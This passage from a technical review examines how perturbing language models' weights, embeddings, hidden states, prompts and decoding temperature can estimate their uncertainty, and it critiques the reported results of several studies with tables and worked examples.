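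Noise improves detection only if wrong answers resemble the second problem more often than right answers do. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between scores from noise and scores from sampling, so the two kinds of variation overlap but are not interchangeable.

Answer entropy cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An even split between 3 and 4 gives 0.69 nats whether every noisy copy of the model is equally likely to give either answer, or half the copies always answer 3 and the other half always answer 4. Telling these cases apart would require several answers from each copy. The score therefore measures total uncertainty, although the noise is added to include the epistemic part.

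### Results on six models

The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, without and with noise for five of the models Liu and colleagues tested. CSQA is a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 51.4 ± 0.8 → 57.1 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.5 → 61.7 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 0.1 → 69.4 ± 0.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 65.9 ± 0.6 → 72.5 ± 0.5 | 75.1 ± 0.4 → 76.6 ± 0.5 | 82.0 ± 0.1 → 82.0 ± 0.1 |
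| Mistral, 7 billion | 78.1 ± 0.3 → 81.3 ± 0.4 | 73.0 ± 0.5 → 75.0 ± 0.4 | 77.6 ± 0.1 → 79.4 ± 0.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 71.6 ± 0.5 → 76.1 ± 0.5 | 70.6 ± 0.4 → 71.6 ± 0.4 | 74.0 ± 0.1 → 75.1 ± 0.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 77.2 ± 0.3 → 79.3 ± 0.3 | 67.6 ± 1.0 → 69.1 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 0.1 → 75.1 ± 0.1 |

For the sixth model, Llama-3.2-3B, noise raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 76.5 to 82.7. Noise never lowered the AUROC in the table, but the gain depended heavily on the task. For the five models shown, it averaged 4.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA, where Phi-3's AUROC did not change.

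The ± figures come from sampling new answers to the same questions, so they don't include variation from the choice of test questions. With 1,300 problems, half of them answered incorrectly, an AUROC near 75 has a standard error of about 1.3 points from that source alone. The error in the difference between two methods is smaller, because both answer the same problems. The gains of three to seven points on GSM8K are probably real, but the gains of about one point on the commonsense questions are less certain.

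Answer length may explain part of the difference between tasks. A worked solution has many steps where noise can change the result, while a trivia answer is often just a name.

Liu and colleagues found the benefit with answer entropy and with other measures of how much the samples differ. But all six models are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the gain on GSM8K was smallest for the largest model.

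### How much noise can a model take?

Liu and colleagues choose α using validation questions separate from the test set. If α is too small, the ten copies are nearly identical and the method reduces to ordinary sampling. If it is too large, the noise changes right answers as easily as wrong ones, and the entropy no longer distinguishes them.

A noise level that works well for one model may be useless for another. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much noise eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could tolerate. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer, but only at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. In one test, the model was given two sentences and had to identify the one the researchers had disturbed. In another,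 it answered a very easy question, such as which of two sentences was about animals. They repeated both tests with dropout.

| Model | Largest noise (σ) the model did not notice | Largest noise (σ) that left easy answers intact | Largest dropout rate that left easy answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
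| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

"Intact" means that accuracy on the easy questions stayed at 95 per cent or more. The largest noise that leaves these answers intact differs almost 70-fold between Mistral and Seed, and more than fivefold between two Qwen models of similar size. Noise that has no noticeable effect on Seed would ruin Llama's answers to easy questions.

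Models differ much less in how much dropout they tolerate than in how much fixed noise they tolerate. The largest harmless dropout rates disturb the output vector by about 0.9 to 2.5 times its length, less than a threefold range. This is probably because activations are much larger in some models than in others, and dropout changes each value in proportion to its size while fixed noise does not. Setting α as a fraction of a model's typical activation might therefore make it easier to carry over from one model to another. The setting would still need validation, because the comprehension questions were so easy that noise that didn't affect those answers could still cause errors in a calculation of several steps.

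Noise between the two limits affected the models' computations but did not change their answers to easy questions. An uncertainty method needs noise of about that size. Testing on easy questions could not show whether the answers that do change in this range are mostly wrong.

The effect of noise also depends on which layers receive it. Models found the perturbed sentence slightly more easily when Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed only the first third of the layers than when they perturbed all of them. Noise added in early layers passes through all the later ones, so a model may tolerate less of it there than in the upper layers, where Liu and colleagues add it.

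### Finding the step that went wrong

Answer entropy gives one number for a whole solution, so it doesn't show where a long derivation went wrong. Wen and colleagues' embedding noise method, which exposed the misplaced football player, scores each token instead. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the embeddings of the finished response, repeat this 20 times, and compute each token's variance score from the results. A token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so each noisy run computes every token's probability at once.

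When the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the one it writes a probability of p, small noise produces a score of about

Pert ≈ (1 − p)² × variance of the written token's logit lead

The second factor is the new information, because the first comes from the unaltered model. The first factor is also nearly zero when p is close to 1. For a token with a probability of 0.999 to score as high as one with 0.5, its lead would have to vary 500 times as much. Embedding noise can therefore fail to reveal a confident mistake. In one case, a Qwen model correctly worked out that a tractor was the second oldest of five vehicles, then listed it as the second newest. The score rose a little at "Tractor" but was higher at the harmless words "ranking" and "Newest".

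Wen and colleagues also have a version that replaces chance with a deliberate push. It computes the gradient of the whole response's log-probability with respect to the embeddings H, and moves every coordinate by a small amount η in the direction that makes the response less likely:

Ĥ = H − η · sign(∇ ln p(response | H))

A token's score is the resulting fall in its log-probability, ln p(xₜ | H) − ln p(xₜ | Ĥ). The default η is 0.0001. Computing the scores takes one backward pass and one forward pass instead of 20 forward passes.

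The two versions can rank tokens differently. For example, if embeddings have two coordinates, the log-probabilities of the two tokens in a response could have gradients (3, −1) and (1, 2).

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Score from random noise | 10σ² | 5σ² |
| Score from the directed push | 2η | 3η |

The gradients add up to (4, 1), so the push lowers both coordinates. For the first token, the small rise from lowering the second coordinate partly offsets the larger fall from lowering the first coordinate, so this token gets the lower score. The effect of random noise depends on the squared slopes, so the two coordinates' contributions cannot cancel. The directed score favours tokens that depend on the context in the same way as the rest of the response.

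### Comparison with weight noise and token probabilities

For the main test, Wen and colleagues collected responses with reasoning errors and split them into sentences. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, since later errors may follow logically from the first. A human inspector agreed with its choice in 93.9 per cent of 180 cases. Each sentence's score was the highest of any token in it, and the method succeeded if the first wrong sentence scored in the top 10 per cent. Choosing sentences at random would succeed slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, because the rule always flags at least one sentence.

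The table gives success rates, in per cent, on 300 responses with wrong final answers for each model and task. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each figure has a 95 per cent margin of error of up to about six points. CCP is a probability score that discounts alternatives with the same meaning. Graph Uncertainty samples more responses and checks whether each step recurs in them.

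| Method | Maths, Llama | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Mistral | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen | Logic, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 18 | 21 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 17 |
| Token entropy | 19 | 24 | 14 | 21 | 26 | 15 |
| CCP | 19 | 31 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 20 |
| Graph Uncertainty | 20 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 30 | 15 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Random embedding noise | 40 | 32 | 32 | 34 | 39 | 28 |
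| Directed embedding push | 45 | 35 | 35 | 43 | 40 | 36 |

On Mistral, token probability and entropy do little better than guessing, and both kinds of noise beat them by a wide margin. With Llama on mathematics, the directed push finds more than twice as many first errors. This is stronger evidence for perturbation than TokUR's results on whole answers, because the length of a response cannot help a method choose among the steps within it.

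The comparison with TokUR is slightly uneven because Wen and colleagues used 20 draws for their own random noise but only two noisy copies for TokUR, with a noise strength of 0.001, which they chose after searching for good settings. But the number of draws cannot explain the directed push's lead, because the directed push uses a single change. Raising the number of random noise draws from 10 to 20 also helped only slightly, and raising it to 40 hardly helped at all.

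The directed push has a narrower lead over CCP with Qwen. When each method could flag 20 per cent of the steps, the directed push found the first error in 52 per cent of the mathematics responses and 57 per cent of the logic ones, compared with 50 and 55 for CCP. In the first version of the paper, random noise did worse than token probability with Qwen on one logic task, putting objects in order, but that test had only 50 responses.

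Wen and colleagues also tested two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The responses averaged about 2,000 tokens. When each method flagged 10 per cent of the steps, the directed push found the first error in 32 and 36 per cent of responses, CCP in 23 and 30 per cent, and random noise in 26 and 29 per cent. Only the directed push has a visible lead, and even that is uncertain with 100 responses per model. They did not test TokUR because its weight noise would have needed special adaptation to both models.

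### Correct steps that could have gone wrong

A model can get a step right by luck. To look for such cases, Wen and colleagues took error-free responses to questions on which the model's samples often disagreed. They regenerated each flagged sentence ten times from the text before it and counted how often the new version was wrong. In one algebra solution, the noise flagged a correct "34" in a numerator. When they regenerated that sentence, the model wrote 32 five times and 38 once.

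In Llama's mathematics, the riskiest sentence among the top 10 per cent flagged by the directed push went wrong in 31 per cent of regenerations on average. The figure was 27 per cent for random noise and 22 to 23 per cent for TokUR, token entropy and token probability. The margin of error is about five points. The directed push led the last three methods by at least six points with both Llama and Qwen, on mathematics and on logic, while random noise was barely ahead of TokUR on Llama's logic problems. Here the score predicts what the model would do on another attempt, which is closer to uncertainty than a count of errors is.

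The scores rank steps within one response and may not be comparable between responses. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest first deciding whether an answer is doubtful, for instance by sampling, and looking for the weak step only if it is. They simulated this with GPT-5.6 as the inspector. When no answer appeared in more than seven of ten samples, GPT-5.6 checked the flagged steps and explained any error it found, and the smaller model revised its solution.

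On 100 precalculus problems, Llama's accuracy with majority voting was 43 per cent. Revision after a stronger model inspected the top 10 per cent of steps raised this to 51 per cent when the steps were selected with the directed push, 47 with random noise, 46 with TokUR and 44 with token entropy. When the stronger model inspected 20 per cent of the steps, the directed push and plain token probability both reached 54 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the stronger model's advice, and selecting the right steps mainly reduces the number to check. Each figure has a standard error of about five points.

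### Weaker results on facts

Embedding noise did much worse than Graph Uncertainty, which relies on sampling, at finding false statements in FactScore biographies. Graph Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.778 with Llama, 0.878 with Qwen and 0.887 with Mistral. The directed push scored 0.678, 0.599 and 0.586, and random noise scored slightly lower than the directed push with all three models.

Wen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the errors have different sources. Adding noise to the embeddings tests how strongly a token depends on the text before it. A wrong sum conflicts with numbers already in the text, but a false date of birth comes from the model's weights, so the text may contain no support for it that noise could disrupt. This explanation does not directly apply to the method of Liu and colleagues, which adds noise inside the upper layers, yet their gains were also much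 smaller on trivia than on arithmetic.

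## Can directed changes to the final hidden state calibrate confidence in one answer?

Wen and colleagues apply their directed push to the embeddings, so its effect passes through every layer of the model. CCPS, introduced by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, instead pushes on the final hidden state. It is designed to estimate the probability that a finished answer is correct. The language model stays frozen, and a small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, converts the effects of the push into that probability.

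### Five steps away from the chosen token

For each token t in the answer, CCPS takes the final hidden state h that produced it and computes the gradient of −ln p(t | h) with respect to h. The token's probability falls most steeply in the direction of this gradient. Dividing the gradient by its own length gives a direction d of length 1, and CCPS moves the hidden state along it in five steps:

hₛ = h + 4s · d, for s = 1 to 5

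The hidden state moves by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and the output matrix produces new logits at each step. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same steps for every model and stopped at 20 because the models' output distributions began to turn into gibberish at about that distance.

The direction has a simple form. Let wⱼ be the row of the output matrix that belongs to token j, called its output embedding. The gradient is then

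Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − wₜ

so the push leads away from the chosen token's embedding and towards the probability-weighted average of all the embeddings. If only two tokens, a and b, have any real probability, the push points straight from one embedding to the other. The logit lead of a then shrinks steadily with the distance moved, ε:

new lead = old lead − ε × ‖w_a − w_b‖

The choice flips when ε equals the original logit lead divided by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. Suppose two tokens each lead their only rival by 3 logits, so each has a probability of 0.953. The first token's embedding is 0.5 away from its rival's, and the second token's is 0.1 away from its rival's.

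| Distance moved | Probability, embeddings 0.5 apart | Probability, embeddings 0.1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.931 |
| 8 | 0.269 | 0.900 |
| 12 | 0.047 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.731 |

When the embeddings are 0.5 apart, the choice flips at a distance of 6, between the first and second steps. If they are 0.1 apart, it would flip only at a distance of 30, so it stays the same through all five steps. Token probability alone could not distinguish the two cases.

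This advantage mostly disappears on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The output embeddings of A, B, C and D are the same for every question, so if two letters share nearly all the probability, the flip distance is the logit lead divided by a constant for that pair. Only the rest of the vocabulary can add further information, because a large step can raise the probability of tokens that were unlikely at first.

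### Nearest flip or average sensitivity

Random noise almost never points in the direction that CCPS computes. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a random vector of length 20 typically moves it only about 20/√4,096 = 0.31 units along any given direction. With embeddings 0.5 apart, that changes the lead by about 0.16 logits, while a directed push of the same length changes it by 10. Random noise therefore measures average sensitivity over all directions, whereas CCPS uses a directed push to find the nearest point where the answer changes. With more than two candidates, it finds that point only approximately, because it computes the direction once and aims at the average of the rivals instead of the closest one.

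The two kinds of measurement can disagree completely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, define a safety margin for the final hidden state based on average sensitivity:

margin = c / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² )

Here w̄ is the probability-weighted average embedding and c is the largest acceptable change in the probabilities. If k tokens are equally likely and each lies at distance R from the average, the margin is c√k/R. The margin for an even spread over 1,000 tokens is 22 times that of an even split between two, although any push could change the top choice in either case. The spread-out prediction counts as stable because no single probability can change much when all of them are tiny.

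In practice too, a large margin can mean either a firm choice or hardly any preference. Over 309 varied prompts, the margin had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. Over 360 prompts with confident predictions, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the margin instead rose with the top token's logit lead, with a correlation of 0.62.

### From 75 measurements to one probability

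CCPS records 75 numbers for each token. Twelve describe the undisturbed state, including the token's probability, the entropy and the gap between the top two logits. Three describe the push as a whole: the length of the gradient, the distance at which the top choice flips, and the total fall in the token's log-probability. The other 60 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each of 15 quantities measured at every step, such as the new entropy, the KL divergence from the original distribution, and whether the top choice has changed.

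One of those quantities, the distance between the old and new hidden states, is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for every token by construction. Its four summaries are therefore constant apart from rounding and carry no information. Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained the classifier repeatedly with one feature left out each time and concluded that the set was not redundant, but these four features clearly are. Changes of the top choice were among the most useful features on the standard test questions, while the size of the shift in the whole distribution mattered more on harder questions.

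For multiple-choice answers, the classifier is a network with only 9,542 parameters. It is trained first to place the features of correct answers close together and far from those of wrong answers, and then to predict whether an answer is correct. For written answers, a slightly larger network processes the features of all the tokens in order.

Both versions need answers labelled as correct or incorrect. Each language model answered about 18,600 training questions in each format, drawn from 16 public question sets. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the written answers matched the reference answers.

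### Results on three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the training questions did not come from it. The other two tests were MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and often more options, and an open-ended version of MMLU in which the model writes up to 30 tokens. The two strongest baselines were LitCab, which learns a correction to the logits, and Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

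The table gives the better of these two baselines on each measure, followed by CCPS. Calibration error is in per cent.

| Model | MMLU error | MMLU AUROC | MMLU-Pro error | MMLU-Pro AUROC | Open-ended error | Open-ended AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7 → 6.5 | 0.771 → 0.771 | 16.6 → 4.5 | 0.636 → 0.679 | 8.8 → 8.0 | 0.709 → 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.1 → 6.3 | 0.653 → 0.816 | 20.4 → 4.2 | 0.680 → 0.740 | 9.4 → 6.7 | 0.693 → 0.666 |
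| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 → 5.8 | 0.782 → 0.833 | 17.8 → 4.5 | 0.601 → 0.772 | 10.8 → 6.8 | 0.682 → 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.2 → 6.3 | 0.672 → 0.828 | 38.0 → 4.6 | 0.703 → 0.778 | 22.9 → 8.7 | 0.623 → 0.664 |

Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test, CCPS had about 55 per cent lower calibration error than the better of the two baselines, a 21 per cent lower Brier score, and an AUROC six percentage points higher. It improved calibration consistently, but on open-ended questions Calibration-Tuning ranked the answers of the two smaller models better than CCPS did.

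Both baselines were badly calibrated on Qwen2.5-32B, which slightly inflates the average reduction. The paper's other baselines had lower errors on that model. Compared with the best of all the baselines each time, the average reduction is about 51 per cent.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report a five-point gain in accuracy. This accuracy appears to be the share of answers that the classifier correctly labels as right or wrong. It cannot be the language model's accuracy, because CCPS never changes an answer. On MMLU with Qwen2.5-32B, the reported accuracy was 84.1 per cent, and labelling every answer right would have scored about 82 per cent.

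The CCPS paper doesn't compare its method with temperature scaling of the answer letters' own probabilities, which was hard to beat in the comparison of LoRA adapters. It does include temperature scaling, but applies it to the model's reply when asked whether its answer is correct. For three of the four models, those replies were no better than guessing at distinguishing correct MMLU answers from wrong ones. It is therefore unclear whether CCPS improves on scaling the letter probabilities, the easiest way to correct multiple-choice confidence.

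### Medical questions and other new data

MMLU already differs from the training questions, so the main results are a test of transfer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried CCPS on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with Calibration-Tuning as the baseline. On the multiple-choice version, calibration error was 11.0 per cent for Llama, 13.8 for Qwen2.5-14B, 21.2 for Mistral and 12.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. These errors were lower than the baseline's for all four models, but about two to four times as high as on MMLU. AUROC was between 0.739 and 0.768 for three of the models but only 0.545 for Mistral, which had the highest AUROC of the four on MMLU.

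CCPS transferred less well in an outside test. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, compared it with their own method on three models with 7 billion parameters. When the training and test questions both came from MMLU, CCPS had a calibration error of 7.4 to 8.4 per cent. When the researchers trained on two other question sets and tested on four more, covering science, commonsense and mathematics, its error averaged about 25 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the models' own probabilities. CCPS had the higher error in nine of 12 cases. CORAL, which reads activations without perturbing them, averaged about 7 per cent.

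This test may not be entirely fair to CCPS. Miao and colleagues trained it on two question sets instead of 16. They describe CCPS as contrastive learning on the activations of right and wrong answers, and don't mention a push in that description. Their version also slightly changed the models' accuracy, which the original cannot do.

### Does the push itself help?

After the push, the output matrix converts the moved vector directly into logits, and no attention head or feed-forward network runs again. All 75 features are therefore fixed functions of the original hidden state and the output matrix. Noise in the weights or in earlier layers makes the model recompute its answer, so it can reveal information that the final hidden state doesn't show. The CCPS push can only put information that is already there into a form that a small classifier can use more easily.

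Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested its contribution by training the classifier on different subsets of the features. These are averages over the four models:

| Features | MMLU AUROC | MMLU error | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MMLU-Pro error | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from the undisturbed state | 0.64 | 14.9 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.53 | 16.0 |
| 63 from the push | 0.73 | 9.2 | 0.68 | 8.1 | 0.62 | 10.5 |
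| All 75 | 0.81 | 6.3 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 0.68 | 7.6 |

At face value, the directed change to the hidden state matters more than the undisturbed state, and using both works best. Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro is an exception, since the change alone, the undisturbed state alone and the two together all had an AUROC of about 0.78.

But the classifier with 12 features did worse than it should have. Its inputs include the exact probability of the chosen letter. The self-consistency baseline only estimates that probability, by sampling letters repeatedly and counting how often they agree, yet it often ranked answers much better. On MMLU with Llama, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.563 for the classifier. On MMLU-Pro with Mistral, it had 0.730, compared with 0.545. Training apparently failed to make good use of the undisturbed features, which exaggerates the benefit of the push.

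The paper's comparison with hidden-state probes has a similar problem. SAPLMA is a small network that predicts correctness directly from a hidden state. Its AUROC on the final hidden state was between 0.49 and 0.51 in all 12 combinations, no better than guessing.

The same group later got very different results with models that answer questions about images. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), they trained each method on 20,000 such questions and tested it on seven datasets with five models. CCPS had an average AUROC of 0.631 and a calibration error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 0.729 and 12.2 per cent for SAPLMA. A carefully tuned probe, which read one undisturbed hidden state before the model began to answer, did better than both, with 0.766 and 9.3 per cent. With one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC of CCPS was 0.449, so it tended to give wrong answers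 higher confidence than right ones.

The tuned probe benefited from a search for good settings, while CCPS kept its published design. But SAPLMA also kept its published design and still did better than CCPS. The fixed distance of 20 may also suit some models badly, because models differ widely in how much noise they can tolerate. A fair test would tune CCPS and a probe on the same hidden state equally well, and add a version of CCPS that pushes the hidden state in a random direction. None of these papers reports such a test.

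*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) describes a different design, in which a probe receives hidden states from three layers together with the perturbation strength. Training requires the probe's confidence to fall as the perturbation grows, so observing that fall afterwards is not evidence that the model was unsure.

### Following the hidden state from layer to layer

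Some methods look for stability in the model's ordinary computation, without perturbing it. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a score that requires neither repeated answers nor answers marked right or wrong. Bu, Zou and colleagues had noticed that a token's hidden state settles in an earlier layer when the model is confident of that token than when it is uncertain.

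For each token, they compute the cosine similarity s(ℓ) between the hidden state after layer ℓ and the one after the last layer, L. They smooth this curve and find the layer τ where it bends most sharply, ignoring the earliest layers. Two scores describe the curve before and after the bend:

semantic stability = 1 − variance of s over layers 1 to τ

convergence confidence = average rise in s per layer from τ to L

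High values of both scores are supposed to indicate confidence. The method averages the two scores for each token, then sums these averages over the answer, weighting each token by how much attention it receives from a chosen attention head.

The convergence score measures less than its name suggests. The final state's similarity to itself is 1, so the rises between layers add up to 1 − s(τ), and the score is

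(1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

The score doesn't depend on the path between the bend and the final layer, so a steady rise in similarity and an uneven one can score the same. It also gives lower scores to tokens that settle early, which contradicts the observation that motivated the method. In a model with 32 layers and a bend at layer 22, a token whose similarity is 0.4 at the bend scores 0.06, while one already at 0.9 scores 0.01.

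Even so, the combined score ranked first in all 24 combinations of model and question set that Bu and colleagues tested. They used six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four question-answering sets. The combined score's average AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy and 0.665 for SAR, a baseline that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. On GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combined score reached 0.706 and semantic entropy reached 0.578.

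It is less clear why the method works. Used alone, the stability score had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.71, and the convergence score between 0.47 and 0.68. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.474 separately but 0.767 combined. Two nearly useless scores can combine into a good one if their errors cancel, but Bu and colleagues do not show that this happens. Attention weighting also made a large difference in some cases. On search-engine questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing it with a plain average lowered the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.685.

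The score barely correlated with semantic entropy (at most 0.135), so combining the two might help. Unlike the output of CCPS, the score is not a probability, and Bu and colleagues do not report calibration error. The score and CCPS have not been compared directly. *Trust in One Round* (2026) describes a related method that also uses a single pass but measures how smoothly the hidden states change from one token to the next.

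Both approaches have difficulty with long reasoning. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), the CCPS group ruled out CCPS for answers of thousands of tokens, because it would have to perturb the hidden state at every token. Instead, they tested probes that used unperturbed hidden states sampled at intervals, on six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. More elaborate probes did not reliably beat simple ones, and the highest average AUROC, 0.672, came from a classifier that used only the text of the reasoning.

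## What does varying the decoding settings measure?

Decoding settings are the easiest to change because this requires no access to the weights or hidden states. Some researchers describe their method as perturbing the model but only run the same prompt several times under fixed settings, which is ordinary sampling. Others change the settings, for example by raising the temperature or switching from greedy decoding to beam search, and measure how the answer changes.

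### What temperature does to a single token

Suppose again that three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. Temperature changes their probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

All three rows come from the same logits. The probability of token i at temperature T is its probability at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T and rescaled:

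p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

A model's probabilities for the next token at one temperature determine its probabilities at every other temperature, so running the model again at a new temperature adds no information about that token.

Temperature can still change which of two predictions looks more doubtful. Suppose one prediction is split evenly between two tokens, while another gives 0.4 to one token and 0.1 to each of six others. At temperature 1 the top probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second prediction looks more doubtful. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.73, so the first does. A low temperature gives less weight to a long tail of unlikely tokens and a high one gives it more, but the results at both temperatures are computed from the same distribution.

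Any gain must come from longer answers. Once one token differs, the model computes its next logits from a different text, so it may follow another line of reasoning. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and at each step the top token has a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 and only one other token is possible. Sampling reproduces the greedy answer in 95 per cent of runs at temperature 0.5, 36 per cent at temperature 1 and 2 per cent at temperature 2. Sampling at a higher temperature produces the alternatives more often, but sampling at temperature 1 could produce the same texts.

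Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every run, whether the top token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which measured political leanings in language models, found that greedy decoding can make a model look more stable than it is. The uncertainty still appears when the prompt is reworded, but not when the same prompt is repeated.

A study that samples at only one temperature still has to choose which one. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sorted solutions by whether the entropy of sampled completions changed steadily in one direction during the reasoning. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, solutions with a steady trend were correct more often than the others, by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about six points, so these results do not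 show that any of the four temperatures is best.

### How high can the temperature go before an answer fails?

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) derived a score from changes in temperature. For each of five models and three question sets, they took 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly in at most five tokens under greedy decoding. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and sampled ten answers at each step. The "breaking temperature" is the first temperature at which fewer than half the answers are correct.

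For a single token, the breaking temperature follows directly from the logits. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the top token's probability falls below one half at a temperature of 2.08. If a token leads k equally likely rivals by L logits, the breaking temperature is

T = L / ln k

If a token leads each of 50 others by 8 logits, its probability falls to one half at a temperature of 2.04, or at 1.16 if there are 1,000 others. If there is only one other token, the leading token's probability stays above one half at any temperature. The score therefore depends heavily on the number of unlikely tokens, and it can miss a close choice between two answers.

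The breaking temperature had an average correlation of −0.48 with the answer's original entropy for most of the models, and only −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Fastowski and colleagues conclude that the two measure different aspects of robustness. But they calculated entropy over only the ten most likely tokens, which leaves out the less likely tokens that matter at high temperatures. The two scores may differ only because they depend on different parts of the same distribution.

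The method also requires knowing the correct answer. The experiment included only questions the model got right, so it cannot show whether wrong answers change sooner as the decoding settings vary. Recording when the model stops giving its greedy answer would remove the need for a reference answer and allow wrong answers to be tested too.

### Early uses on explanations and prompts

Some uncertainty research before these experiments used temperature only as a fixed setting. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) asked GPT models to explain their answers. Its "model probing" used ordinary sampling at a fixed temperature of 1.0, generating five explanations and measuring how well they agreed with the original.

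Tanneru and colleagues used 100 questions from each of five datasets and report that explanations of correct answers were more consistent than explanations of incorrect ones. With model probing, the difference was statistically significant in only two of the ten combinations of model and dataset for which they give tests. Both combinations paired InstructGPT with a mathematics dataset.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, did change the temperature, and combined this with changes to the prompt. Their method generates an answer y₀ from the original prompt, then several more answers from altered prompts. It may paraphrase the question, add harmless punctuation or replace the system message, which gives the model its general instructions. The confidence in y₀ is

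c = Σᵢ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where s is the similarity between two answers and wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original. Small changes to the prompt therefore count more than large ones.

In one example, GPT-3 answered "No" when asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. This was wrong, but the answer had a probability of 92 per cent. Two of four paraphrases of the question changed the answer to "Yes", which lowered the confidence to 50 per cent. The rewording, rather than the temperature, revealed the problem.

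SPUQ had about half the calibration error of the baselines on average across five OpenAI and Google models and four question-answering sets. Raising the temperature used to sample the extra answers generally reduced the error, but drawing a random temperature for each answer did not help. This suggests that temperature helped mainly by correcting overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time but 95 per cent of its samples agree with its answer, giving a calibration error of 0.35. If a higher temperature lowers agreement to 65 per cent on every question, the error falls to 0.05, although right and wrong answers are no easier to tell apart. Temperature scaling can make the same kind of correction without generating extra answers.

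Raising the temperature by the same amount for every extra answer is also very close to ordinary sampling, except that the answer being tested is generated at a lower temperature. Gao and colleagues chose the size of the increase using 30 labelled questions, but the choice depended on which questions they used. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best increase was 0.3 for three of five sets of 30 questions and 1.3 for the other two.

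*SIMBA UQ* (2025) describes a simpler design that samples answers at several temperatures and compares every pair. Answers from high temperatures can then help judge those from low temperatures, even if nobody would want to use the high-temperature answers.

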